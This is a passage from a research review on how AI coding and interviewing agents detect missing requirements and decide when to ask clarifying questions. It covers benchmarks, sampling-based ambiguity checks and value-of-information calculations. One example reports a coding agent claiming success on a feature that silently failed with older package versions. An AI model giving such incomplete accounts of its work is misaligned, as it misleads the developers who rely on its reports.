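Most strikingly, the models hardly ever asked about style. A request for stock searches and reports gives the interviewer two subjects to ask about, but it doesn't mention what the site should look like. The agents in AM-Bench were similarly unlikely to ask about a rule when the request didn't mention one.

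The exact percentages may be unreliable. Jin and colleagues also report that 51% of Claude Opus 4.5's exploratory questions uncovered a requirement. At about six questions per interview, that rate would uncover nearly half of a typical site's requirements, which is hard to reconcile with 8%. Also, no people interviewed the same simulated clients, so the test can't show whether a human analyst would have done better.

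### Comparisons with human interviewers

An older model, GPT-4o, did much better in an earlier study, *LLMREI*. In 33 interviews, students played the owner of a hair and nail salon or of a ski resort business. Each student read a description of the business and then exchanged typed messages with GPT-4o. In about half the interviews, GPT-4o had a three-sentence prompt that told it to "bombard the stakeholder with questions". In the rest, it had a long prompt with interviewing guidelines.

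With the short prompt, GPT-4o brought out 61% of the requirements fully and another 13% partly. But the lists contained only 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the ski resort, and the students had just read about them. This was probably an easier test than ReqElicitGym, so the higher score doesn't mean GPT-4o is the better interviewer.

Student reviewers also rated the interviews for common mistakes. The researchers compared these ratings with ratings of 18 interviews that students had conducted after training on the same mistakes. The chatbot and the students made a similar number of mistakes overall, but the chatbot was better at summarizing the conversation and asking which features mattered most. The researchers didn't measure how many requirements the human interviewers found, so the comparison covers only how the chatbot and the students conducted the interviews.

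GPT-4o relied heavily on generic questions, as the students in Bano and colleagues' study did. Counting those that only needed the name of a feature filled in, 40% of its questions with the short prompt and 57% with the long prompt could have come from a standard list. With the long prompt, GPT-4o made fewer mistakes but also elicited fewer requirements. With either prompt, it ended the interview quickly if the student seemed bored or short of time, sometimes without summarizing or asking who else it should talk to.

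The researchers also trained versions of GPT-3.5 on recordings of 50 real interviews conducted by students, but these models gave incoherent replies and strayed from the purpose of the interview. A version trained on only the ten best interviews did better, though still worse than GPT-4o with a prompt. Models trained on novices' interviews may learn to repeat the novices' mistakes.

*Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) compared single questions from human interviewers and GPT-4o instead of whole interviews. Four trained interviewers, all with at least two years' experience in the software industry, had conducted 14 interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails or clinics. For each of 20 questions sampled from these interviews, GPT-4o generated an alternative from the preceding conversation. One group of 64 people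 rated the human questions and another group of 64 rated GPT-4o's. The ratings for relevance, clarity and informativeness didn't differ significantly.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o a specific mistake to avoid, taken from a list of 14 they had compiled from earlier research. The list included accepting a contradictory answer, leaving a tacit assumption unexamined, using jargon and asking the stakeholder to design the solution. A human analyst with three years' experience in requirements research wrote questions to avoid the same mistakes. Raters who didn't know who had written each question preferred GPT-4o's in 87 of 128 pairs. They also rated its questions as more relevant, clearer and more informative.

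This is the best result for a model compared with a person in these studies, but it rests on one analyst. Nobody asked an interviewee the questions, so "informative" means that internet users expected a good answer. By its own assessment, GPT-4o avoided all 14 mistakes in only 1 of 30 questions, though 28 avoided at least 11.

A model could also help by comparing each answer with everything the client has already said, to detect contradictions like the one in the physician's account of his skin-diagnosis software. People have trouble listening, remembering and planning a question at the same time. In the transcripts, 104 of the human interviewers' 146 questions depended on nothing said before the previous turn. Shen and colleagues didn't test this use of a model, because they gave GPT-4o only a short stretch of conversation.

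### A checklist from other projects

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, tried these earlier prompts on the 101 websites, along with a more structured method called OntoAgent. OntoAgent uses an ontology, here a checklist arranged as a tree. The top level covers interaction, content and style. Each branches into subjects such as search or login, and each subject into details such as filters or sorting rules, with a suggested question for each.

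A language model builds the checklist from descriptions of other websites, five for each of ten types of site. When it finds something new in a description, it tries to fit it under an existing subject before adding another. The interview then goes as follows:

1. The agent scores the parts of the checklist by how closely they relate to the client's request.
2. Before each question, it ranks the remaining details again in light of the conversation and picks one.
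3. It writes a question about that detail that fits the conversation.
4. It reads the answer and marks the detail as wanted or unwanted. If the client rejects a whole subject, such as login, it drops every detail under that subject.
5. After several fruitless questions about one aspect, it asks whether the client has any other requirements of that kind. If not, it drops the whole aspect.
6. It stops when nothing on the checklist remains or after 20 turns.

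| Method | All hidden requirements | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 13% | 19% | 13% | Under 1% |
| *LLMREI*, long prompt | 38% | 56% | 50% | 5% |
| *LLMREI*, short prompt | 39% | 59% | 51% | 9% |
| List of interviewer mistakes | 52% | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 74% | 64% | 55% |

The three-sentence prompt from *LLMREI* found three times as many requirements as the basic prompt. The poor results in the first test of seven models therefore seem to owe a lot to their instructions. (The comparison may not be exact. The figures for the basic prompt are identical to those published earlier for GPT-5.2, although the paper attributes them to GPT-5.1.)

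Adding the checklist alone to the basic prompt raised the share from 13% to 41%. Starting with the most relevant parts raised it to 58%, ranking the details again before each question to 64%, and dropping unwanted branches to 69%. OntoAgent also worked with six other models, where the share was between 55% and 68%.

Most of OntoAgent's advantage over the list of mistakes comes from style, where the test favors OntoAgent. The checklist's three aspects are the same three categories the researchers used to sort the hidden requirements. Its details come from the same collection as the test websites, but from a separate part, so OntoAgent couldn't have memorized the answers. The checklist did, however, indicate what kinds of answer to expect. Agarwal and Tanniru's structured interviews had a similar advantage. A checklist of interaction, content and style might never lead an agent to ask which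 laws apply to a site.

The evidence from human stakeholders is limited. Six students talked to OntoAgent and to the three other prompted interviewers about the salon and the ski resort. They rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7, compared with 5.11 for the next best interviewer.

Structure can also come from software that supports a human interviewer. Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026), in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, compared 21 untrained interviewers who used an AI assistant to 22 trained interviewers who wrote their own scripts. The assistant wrote a script in advance, showed which topics had come up and suggested follow-up questions on request.

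The assisted interviewers covered fewer topics (9.6 on average, compared with 14.5) but asked three times as many follow-up questions about each. Their interviews were much longer and produced fewer requirements per turn, but a higher proportion of those requirements were concrete. The scripts probably explain much of the difference, since the AI's scripts had about half as many topics as the human ones. The interviewers liked the topic tracker best. They used only 28 of the 140 suggested questions word for word, often because the conversation had moved on before the suggestions appeared.

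### From the client's answer to working software

An agent can learn a requirement and still misunderstand it or fail to build it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures these failures separately, using 100 tasks drawn from real jobs on Upwork, a freelancing website. Each client had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra read the original requests and conversations to identify what each client needed, and two human reviewers checked the tasks for consistency. This produced 512 requirements, each with a question about it and tests for the finished software.

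The agent starts with an incomplete request and some files. It can ask a simulated client as many questions as it likes, but then must finish the job alone. When the conversation ends, the researchers make two copies of the agent in its current state. One answers questions about the requirements and the other builds the software, so the builder can't get hints from those questions.

| Stage | Range across nine models |
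|---|---|
| The client had fully stated a hidden requirement by the end of the conversation | 34% to 54% |
| The agent correctly explained a requirement that the client had fully stated | 82% to 94% |
| The software met an individual requirement | 78% to 89% |
| The software met every requirement of the job | 39% to 67% |

The largest loss came at the first stage, because the agents stopped asking before they had heard about half of the hidden requirements. They made up much of the difference with the files and sensible guesses, so the finished software included more requirements than the client had fully stated. But each job had about five requirements and the software had to meet all of them, so one wrong guess was enough to fail the job.

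Li and colleagues also tested two of the models without a client to question, and separately with the complete requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna finished 6% of the jobs without a client, 49% after questioning one, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash finished 5%, 39% and 71%. For both models, roughly half of the failures after questioning the client seem to come from missing or misunderstood information, and the rest from difficulty building the software.

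Sometimes an agent explained a requirement correctly and then failed to build it. In one job, the program had to report an error if it received malformed historical data, but accept an empty history. GPT-5.6 Luna explained this correctly, but its program converted whatever it received into a list. This turned one kind of malformed data into a valid empty history, so the program reported no error. Across the nine models, 6% to 8% of all requirements were explained correctly but not met by the software.

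When agents could keep asking questions while they worked, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Their explanations of the requirements also got worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new information, though they didn't test this explanation.

### Needs that nobody voiced

The interviewers in these tests look for requirements that the client could state. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) presents LENS, a method that searches transcripts of completed interviews for requirements that nobody stated. The researchers tried it on twelve interviews from eSentire, a cybersecurity company, in which staff spent about an hour describing how they worked and what slowed them down.

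LENS first extracts the requests people made. It then combines the transcript with a description of the company's software tools, looks for slow or repetitive work, and proposes ways to automate it. For example, team leads were spending two hours a month per analyst listening to recorded calls. LENS proposed software that would transcribe the calls and check their quality, and explained which of the company's tools could do it.

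The twelve interviews contained only 16 explicit requests. At its best setting, LENS found all of them and added six that nobody had made, mostly by treating a complaint about manual work as a request to automate it. It then proposed 104 needs that nobody had voiced. Two experts at the company judged that 73% and 77% of these would save time. They agreed only moderately on which ones. One expected a large saving from 57% of the proposals and the other from 27%. In about half of their comments, the experts complained of too little technical detail. In others, they pointed out that a proposal depended on access to certain data, or that the suggested tool couldn't do the job.

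The experts judged whether each proposal would be useful to the company, so their ratings show that LENS can produce ideas worth discussing, but not that it recovered what the interviewees had in mind. LENS also looks for things to add, whereas many unstated assumptions are limits on what someone may do. For example, the analysts might object to software that monitors all their calls, or a law might restrict it. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a better definition of an unvoiced need would account for laws, ethics and what stakeholders will accept.

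### Clients who always know the answer

Some findings about human analysts also hold for models. Both tend to stay close to the obvious parts of a subject, and both do better with a plan. Extra time helped the analysts in Madrid very little, just as extra questions did little for GPT-5.2. But the students in Madrid forgot or failed to absorb much of what they heard, while the agents in *SWE-Clar* could usually explain whatever the client had fully stated. The agents had the whole conversation in front of them, while a person would need notes or a recording.

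The choice of client made a large difference in the Madrid experiments, but each of the large model tests uses only one kind of simulated client, so none of them can show whether the client matters as much when a model does the interviewing. Nobody has checked whether a model would interview better if it knew less about the client's field, as Daniel Berry argues people sometimes do.

The simulated clients also make preferences easier to discover than they may be in life. In ReqElicitGym, the client can describe the layout it wants as soon as it is asked, while a real client may not know until she sees two designs side by side. OntoAgent's 55% for style therefore measures how often it raised the right subject, which is only the first step with a person who can't describe her taste. Jin and colleagues checked their simulated client against 33 interviews with people, and it revealed requirements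 at much the same points in the conversation. But those people were playing the salon and ski resort owners, so they had also been told what they wanted.

In an exchange from *LLMREI*, the chatbot asked a student playing the client to describe how a customer would make a booking. The student wasn't sure and asked for help, so the chatbot described a booking process. If a real owner agreed to such a description out of politeness, the transcript would contain a clear requirement that came from the model.

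In another respect, the simulated clients are less helpful than people. When an agent asks the client in *SWE-Clar* for everything it knows, the client is instructed to ask which part of the work the agent means. ReqElicitGym's client answers only what it is asked, while a real client may mention something useful in passing. An interviewer trained on these simulated clients could learn to avoid the open-ended questions that work best when it doesn't know what to ask about.

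Real clients also work out some of what they want during a project, whereas the simulated client knows all its requirements before the agent asks its first question. In the Upwork conversations, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up after the first quarter of the conversation. Some clients may have been slow to mention these, and others may have thought of them only after seeing part of the software.

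## Methods for detecting that something is missing

ReqElicitGym's simulated client reveals a requirement as soon as an interviewer raises the right subject, but an agent can ask only about gaps it has noticed. Researchers have tried to help agents notice gaps by comparing several attempts at the same task, assigning a separate component to look for gaps, and working through a list of things that might be missing. Each method can flag something that was clear enough or miss a real gap.

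### Disagreement between samples

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that receives the same request ten times will usually write ten different programs. If the request is clear, the programs should all do the same thing. If they do different things, the request may have several readings. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, turned this idea into a procedure for short programming problems:

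1. A language model writes some test inputs, and a simple program varies them to make many more, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
2. The model writes several programs for the request.
3. The system runs every program on the same inputs and groups the programs whose outputs match.
4. If there is only one group, the system treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
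5. If there are several groups, the model compares a program from each, works out what might be unclear, and writes questions for the user.

For the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", some programs might sort in ascending order and others in descending order, so the model would ask which order the user wants.

The procedure flagged 140 of 427 problems from MBPP, a crowd-sourced collection of short Python exercises. When ten people answered the resulting questions, GPT-4's success rate on all 427 problems rose from 71% to 81%. The respondents had seen the tests that the finished program had to pass, so they could answer more reliably than a user who hadn't thought about the issue.

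The usual measure of disagreement is entropy, which is zero when all the programs fall into one group and grows as they spread over more groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of programs in group i. Suppose an agent writes ten scripts for the log-file request and runs each on its own copy of a test directory. Six scripts delete files older than 30 days, three delete files older than 90 days, and one deletes files older than a year. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 1.3 bits. The maximum for three groups is about 1.58 bits, when the groups are equal in size. If all ten scripts delete the same files, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because log₂ 1 is 0.

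The test directory has to contain files that some readings of "old" would include and others would not. If every file were either a day old or five years old, all ten scripts would delete the same files, and the agent would wrongly conclude that "old" was clear.

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes ClarifyGPT as treating any entropy above zero as a sign of ambiguity, so one odd program out of ten is enough to trigger a question. A higher threshold would filter out some programs that merely contain a bug, but it could also filter out the right reading. In one of the paper's examples, the request was to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels", and only 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs followed the correct reading. The rest swapped the case of the consonants alone. At that rate, ten samples would all share the wrong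 reading about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Disagreement between programs can also mean that a clear task is difficult. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same signal to find faulty programs, and reports that it identifies about two-thirds of them. An agent that sees its programs disagree can't tell from this alone whether to ask the user for clarification or check its own work.

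### When every sample makes the same assumption

More seriously, a model may misread a request the same way every time. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, call this detrimental semantic collapse. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B write ten programs for each of several hundred problems, then counted the problems for which all ten programs behaved alike and were wrong.

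One MBPP problem asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the problem's tests show that its writer wanted the largest whole number. Because the ten generated programs agreed with one another, a check for disagreement would not have prompted a clarifying question.

This happened in over 10% of the original MBPP problems and about 3% of those in HumanEval, another set of short exercises. In LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, the rate was between 18% and 32%, depending on the model. Richter and Papadakis then used versions of the problems into which other researchers had introduced gaps or contradictions. On MBPP, the rate rose by a factor of 1.45 to 5.53. These are the results for GPT-4.1 mini:

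| Problems | All ten programs agreed and were wrong |
|---|---|
| MBPP, original | 11.1% |
| MBPP, made ambiguous | 23.0% |
| MBPP, with requirements removed | 32.3% |
| MBPP, made contradictory | 49.7% |
| HumanEval, original | 3.0% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, original | 32.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 31.9% |

The LiveCodeBench figures are probably weak evidence of missing information. A model can write ten programs with the same mistake because a problem is hard, and the rate hardly changed when the descriptions became less complete. The problems in LiveCodeBench and HumanEval also come with worked examples, which supply some of what the descriptions leave out. The MBPP figures are better evidence, because the rate rose clearly when only the request changed.

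Entropy measures how many readings the model produces, which may be fewer than a person would consider reasonable, so an assumption shared by every sample causes no disagreement. If all ten clean-up scripts rely on the assumption that copies of the logs exist, they will delete the same files on every test. The model has no second reading to compare with the first, like the analyst who assumed that a baby swing "can change" meant a change of speed.

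Taking more samples helps only if the model sometimes produces another reading. Even then, ten matching programs are weak evidence that the next one will match. Richter and Papadakis's formula for how many samples are enough implies that, after ten matches, the next program could still have up to a 26% chance of behaving differently (at 95% confidence). Getting this below 1% would take about 300 samples per problem. For 378 MBPP problems, they estimate that this would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten samples each. Making the model's choices more random is free, but it reduced GPT-4.1 mini's collapse rate on MBPP only from 15.1% at the lowest setting they tried to 10.3% at the highest.

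Disagreement between programs is still useful. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs disagreed 2.79 times as much on the altered problems as on the originals. When GPT-4.1 mini could question a simulated user whenever its programs disagreed, its success rate on the ambiguous MBPP problems rose from 36% to 51%. So an agent has good reason to investigate disagreement, but it shouldn't treat agreement as proof that it has understood the request.

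GPT-4.1 mini had solved 76% of the original problems, so its questions closed less than half of the gap. It asked nothing about the 23% of problems where its programs agreed on a wrong answer from the start. In another 26%, it asked at least one question and still ended with ten programs that agreed and were wrong. Richter and Papadakis explain that the questions come from differences between the model's own programs. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model will ask about empty lists. Similarly, an agent might ask what "old" means, learn that it means 90 days, and write ten new scripts that agree but still assume that the backups work.

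One remedy is to compare the programs with those from other models. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that ambiguity also makes different models less consistent with one another, so it recommends treating a significant divergence as a reason to clarify the request. This could catch an assumption that only one model makes, but it would miss any that the models share, and they may well share the common ones.

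Jia and colleagues instead check the programs against any worked examples in the request. In one case, a user wanted to delete "repeating" connections from a network. All 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs kept the first copy of each connection and deleted the rest, although the user's example showed that every copy should be deleted. The entropy was therefore zero, but none of the programs reproduced the example. An agent cleaning up logs could similarly check its list of files to delete against those the administrator kept last time.

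### A second agent that looks for gaps

An agent busy fixing a bug may not consider whether the bug report is complete. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) therefore splits the work between two agents. The Main Agent explores and edits the code. The Intent Agent follows the record of the Main Agent's actions and looks for missing information. When it finds a gap, the system questions the user before the work continues.

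Edwards and Schuster tested this on shortened bug reports like those that Vijayvargiya and colleagues used, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an open-source harness called OpenHands. They compared it with a single agent that had instructions to check for gaps at every turn, and with several other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Shortened report, no questions | 54.8% |
| Shortened report, one agent checks for gaps and writes the code | 61.2% |
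| Shortened report, a separate agent checks for gaps | 69.4% |
| Shortened report, the agent must ask before it starts | 70.4% |
| Complete report | 70.8% |

Separating the two jobs recovered nearly all of the success lost when the reports were shortened. The timing of the questions may help explain this. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the study for software developers, the single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, when it had probably already committed to an approach. With a separate checker, 42% came early and 43% in the middle.

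The two-agent system asked questions on 344 of the 500 tasks, about three on each. Its choice of tasks was good, as a comparison with the agent that couldn't ask anything shows:

| Tasks | Fixed by the two-agent system | Fixed with no questions |
|---|---|---|
| The 156 on which it asked nothing | 76.9% | 77.6% |
| The 344 on which it asked | 66.0% | 44.5% |

On the tasks where the system asked no questions, not asking barely hurt its performance. On the rest, the agent without answers did much worse. However, how selectively the system asks depends on the model. With Kimi K2.6, it asked questions on 87% of tasks, nearly nine on each, and had the same overall success rate of 69.4%.

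These results show that the system can identify which shortened reports it needs help with. They don't show whether it would refrain from asking when a report is complete, because the researchers had shortened every report. An agent that always asked scored only one percentage point higher, while the Intent Agent avoided interrupting the user on almost a third of the tasks. The Intent Agent may also have been responding to the difficulty of a task, since a hard bug can make an agent hesitate even when the report leaves nothing out.

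A detector can also examine the request before any work begins. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes a coding assistant with a separate model trained to classify requests as clear or unclear. If a request is unclear, another trained model writes a clarifying question. This is simpler than monitoring the agent as it works, but a detector that sees only "delete the old log files" can't detect that the server has three log directories. *HiL-Bench* tests agents on gaps that become visible only as they explore. It finds that even leading models achieve only a fraction of their full-information performance when they must decide whether to ask.

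A second agent may make the same assumptions as the first. If both use the same model, for example, both may believe that servers have backups. The Intent Agent can give more attention to gaps, but it still has to doubt something before it can ask about it. The prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the same limitation. It tells an agent to rate the incompleteness of its instructions from 0 to 1 before each action, and to ask for clarification if the rating passes a threshold. An agent that has settled on a meaning for "old" without noticing the ambiguity could give a rating of 0.

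### Checklists and opposite answers

A checklist can lead an agent to examine a subject that the model has no doubts about. For every request, the agent could look for evidence about the goal, context and constraints. It would then consider whether any rule protects the log files, even though nothing in the administrator's sentence suggests one.

An agent can sometimes find what a request leaves out by comparing the request with its tools' parameters. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, starts from the parameters of each tool and the values they can take. For example, if a deletion tool needs a directory and a minimum age, the agent can see when a request gives neither. But the tool probably has no parameter for whether copies of the files exist, so this method may not reveal that the request leaves that out.

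*Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more flexible method, in which the model works backward from a question to the conditions needed to answer it, then identifies any that are missing. This suits a mathematics problem with an undefined variable or a missing number, but the list of conditions necessary for an action in the world can always be extended, as McCarthy's rowboat example shows.

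*First Ask Then Answer* (Fu and Du, 2025) has the model take the role of an expert and write all its questions at once. These typically cover the user's background, constraints, preferences, surroundings and history. Someone who asks how to manage their diabetes might get questions about medication, diet, exercise and other illnesses. In the paper's tests, the final answers scored about 40% higher overall than answers to a basic prompt. The scores measure answer quality, so they don't show what share of the missing information the questions found. The model also decides for itself what is missing, which makes this a weaker safeguard than a fixed checklist.

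The best evidence that a checklist helps agents find gaps comes from OntoAgent, the website interviewer, but its checklist suited the test unusually well. Nobody appears to have measured how many unstated environment assumptions an agent finds with a general checklist.

Another approach is to suppose that an assumption is false and see what changes, as engineers do in obstacle analysis. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, test something close to this for programming requests:

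1. A model writes as many possible questions about the request as it can, in several rounds, and gives each question two plausible answers.
2. It discards questions that don't concern what the program must do, and questions that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second.
4. The system runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, most programs in one set agree on a result and most in the other agree on a different one.
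5. The model chooses which of the surviving questions to ask, taking account of the answers so far.

This avoids the main weakness of ClarifyGPT, because the system makes the model write programs for a reading it might never have produced by itself. With the log files, the question could be "Does every file have a copy?" The scripts written for "yes" delete the files, while those written for "no" copy them before deleting them. Because the two sets behave differently, the system keeps the question, even if ten ordinary scripts would all have assumed that copies exist. The system also requires the programs within each set to agree, which stops a single faulty program from creating a false difference.

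The second step matters because a model could simply declare the question about backups settled. CONTRA lets the model discard a question as already answered only if it can quote words from the request that support one answer and rule out the other. An agent on a real server could apply the same standard to a log from the backup job.

However, the model still has to think of the question. An agent that had never come across record-keeping laws wouldn't write two scripts and compare what the scripts do. Also, CONTRA deals with what a program should do, and Fang and colleagues didn't test it on facts about a live system.

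### False alarms and misses compared

Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with three other methods on 419 incomplete programming requests and 80 complete ones. Each incomplete request came with a list of questions an agent should ask. The agent could ask up to five questions, and a language model judged whether each one matched the list. The table gives averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A false alarm is a question that matched nothing new on the list, and a miss is a listed question that the agent never asked.

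| Method | False alarms, as a share of questions asked | Misses, as a share of listed questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself whether to ask | 58% | 81% |
| Separate agent (*Ask or Assume?*) | 67% | 76% |
| Disagreement between samples (ClarifyGPT) | 83% | 72% |
| Opposite answers (CONTRA) | 55% | 62% |

Every method missed most of the gaps. ClarifyGPT found more gaps than the separate agent, but five out of six of its questions were false alarms. It missed 63% of the listed questions with GPT-5-mini and 82% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, possibly because the programs Gemini wrote gave conflicting outputs less often.

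The separate agent did much worse here than on bug reports. The problems here were short and self-contained, so it had little work to follow and few chances to discover a gap. The two tests also measure different things, since an agent can fix a bug without asking every question on a prepared list.

CONTRA did best on both measures, though members of the same research group had created the test. Its list of candidate questions was better than the final figures suggest. About half of the listed questions passed the checks, and the agent then dropped some of those when it had to choose at most five. The checks can also reject real gaps. Without the comparison of programs, GPT-5-mini missed 61% of the listed questions instead of 65%, but the share of false alarms rose from 64% to 72%.

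A question counted as a false alarm in this table may still be reasonable, because the list may have omitted it. The 80 complete requests give a stricter test. With the same small model, Qwen3.8-27B, CONTRA and Claude Code's ordinary harness each asked an unnecessary question on 5% of them, while OpenHands did so on 32.5%. On the incomplete requests, Claude Code missed 94% of the listed questions, OpenHands 92% and CONTRA 79%. An agent that asks few unnecessary questions may therefore be failing to notice gaps.

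Finding more gaps made little difference to how many of the finished programs passed their tests. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% passed after CONTRA's questions and 62.5% when the model chose its own questions. The models may have guessed many of the missing details correctly, or failed to use the answers.

Fang and colleagues also built a version of CONTRA that looks for gaps after an agent has finished. One process lists the decisions mentioned in the agent's report, while another reads the request and the changed code without seeing that report. In a demonstration, Claude Code added support for the Brotli compression format to a Python library and reported success. However, the new feature needed a newer version of another package than the library required, so anyone with the older version would get no Brotli support and no warning. CONTRA identified this as a decision for the developer.

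On 40 small programming tasks, the independent review and the agent's own report together listed 262 decisions. The review alone found 116, the report alone listed 89, and only 57 appeared in both. Student analysts and the people who reviewed their recorded interviews also noticed largely different ambiguities. Fang and colleagues didn't ask the developers how many of the 262 decisions they would have wanted to make themselves.

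## Methods for deciding whether and what to ask

An agent that finds a dozen gaps in a request shouldn't ask about all of them. The administrator may not mind saying what he means by "old", but he will lose patience if he also has to confirm the server's name, its time zone and the format of the final report. Decision theorists in the 1960s developed a way to choose, called the value of information. A question is worth asking if its answer is likely to improve the agent's decision enough to justify the trouble of asking.

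Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea to language-model agents:

Value of a question = Σ P(answer) × V(after the answer) − V(now)

V is the expected result of the agent's best available action, given what it believes. To find the value of a question, the agent works out what V would be after each possible answer, averages these values weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the current V. If no question's value exceeds the burden of asking it, the agent acts. Otherwise, it asks the question whose value exceeds that burden by the most.

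### Whether to ask about the backups

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that every old log file has a copy. Freeing the space without losing any records is worth 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. Deleting records that have no copy costs 20, and asking the administrator a question costs 1. If the agent deletes the files without asking, the expected result is:

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5

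If it asks first and gets a correct answer, it deletes the files only when copies exist:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 − 1 = 8.5

So it makes no difference whether the agent asks. But if losing the records has a value of −200, deleting without asking has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5, while asking is still worth 8.5. The agent is 95% confident in both cases, so under a rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure", it would delete the files without asking in both.

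These calculations assume that the administrator knows the answer. He may not have looked at the backup system for months, so when copies are missing, he wrongly says they exist half the time. Or there might be a 30% chance that he says he doesn't know, and the agent then does whatever seemed best before it asked.

| | Lost records cost 20 | Lost records cost 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 8.5 | −0.5 |
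| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, and he always knows | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Ask, and he misses half of the cases with no copies | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Ask, and 30% of the time he doesn't know | 8.2 | 5.65 |

When the loss is 20, an unreliable answer isn't worth the interruption. When the loss is 200, the agent should still ask, but it gains much less. If he falsely reassured the agent in more than 85% of the cases where no copies exist, the agent would do better to leave the files alone.

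The agent may also have better options than these. If it could find out for certain whether copies exist by restoring some files as a test, with a penalty of 0.2, that would be worth 9.3. If it could move the files to another disk, with an extra penalty of 0.5, that would be worth 9.5 whether or not copies exist, so it would have no reason to ask about copies.

### Where the numbers come from

The numbers above are invented, but a real agent must be given such numbers or estimate them. Dong and colleagues supplied most of them in their tests. A correct guess in an animal guessing game was worth 1, a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10, and each question carried a fixed penalty. The agent chose from prepared lists of actions and questions. It estimated the probabilities by prompting a language model to state how likely each possibility was. These estimates were reasonably accurate for animals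 but less so for diagnoses.

The value-of-information method did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition. It did worse in the other two, where questions carried a high penalty. In one of these, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0. With accurate estimates, it should rarely have asked questions whose penalty outweighed their benefit, so its estimates of how much it would learn were probably too high.

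Small errors in a probability can reverse the decision when the possible loss is large. If losing the records counts as a loss of 200, the agent should ask when it is 99% sure that copies exist (an expected value of 8.9, against 7.9 for deleting at once) but not when it is 99.9% sure (8.99 against 9.79). Probably no one can tell whether they are 99% or 99.9% sure about somebody else's backups. An agent that has never considered that copies might be missing in effect gives that possibility a probability of zero. Asking then has no value in the calculation, however large the loss, so the calculation can't replace methods for noticing gaps in a request.

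The loss is no easier to estimate, especially if it falls on an auditor whom neither the agent nor the administrator has in mind. Dong and colleagues also assign the same penalty to every question, which they describe as a simplification, though a user probably minds the fifth question more than the first. Pu and colleagues measured how much agents gained from each question but left the burden on the user's time for future work.

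*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard that requires an agent to look or ask before certain actions, however unlikely a mistake is. An agent can follow a rule like "always test a backup before deleting records" without estimating a probability. People still have to decide which actions need such a rule, but that depends mainly on how bad a mistake would be, which they can often judge better than how likely it is.

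### Counting the possible settings

Suri and colleagues calculate probabilities from the settings a tool needs instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. The deletion tool needs a directory and a minimum age. Suppose the server has three log directories and the age can be 30, 60, 90 or 365 days. With no other information, each of the 12 combinations has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. Learning the age would leave three combinations and raise the agent's chance of guessing correctly to 1 in 3, while learning the directory would leave four and raise it only to 1 in 4, so the agent asks about the age first.

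The method subtracts a penalty each time a question is about a setting the agent has already asked about. The penalty reduced the number of questions by 18% to 27% and hardly affected accuracy. With GPT-4o on ambiguous requests, the agent got 59.7% of tool calls right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The most accurate alternative got 55.7% right and asked 2.56.

The drawback is that all wrong calls count equally. The agent asks about the age because it has more possible values than the directory, even though choosing the wrong directory might destroy the billing records. It also asked roughly one question per task when the request was already complete.

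### Which missing facts matter

Another approach is to learn from experience which information helps. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, started with 112 bug reports that programmers had judged seriously incomplete, and sorted what was missing into six types. They later used the weights in this table to train a model to ask questions:

| Type of information | Example | Reports that lacked it | Weight |
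|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | The message that appears when the program fails | 65% or 33% | 0.340 |
| Implementation details | Which function to change | 37% | 0.184 |
| Version and environment | The version of Python | 3% | 0.163 |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 12% | 0.143 |
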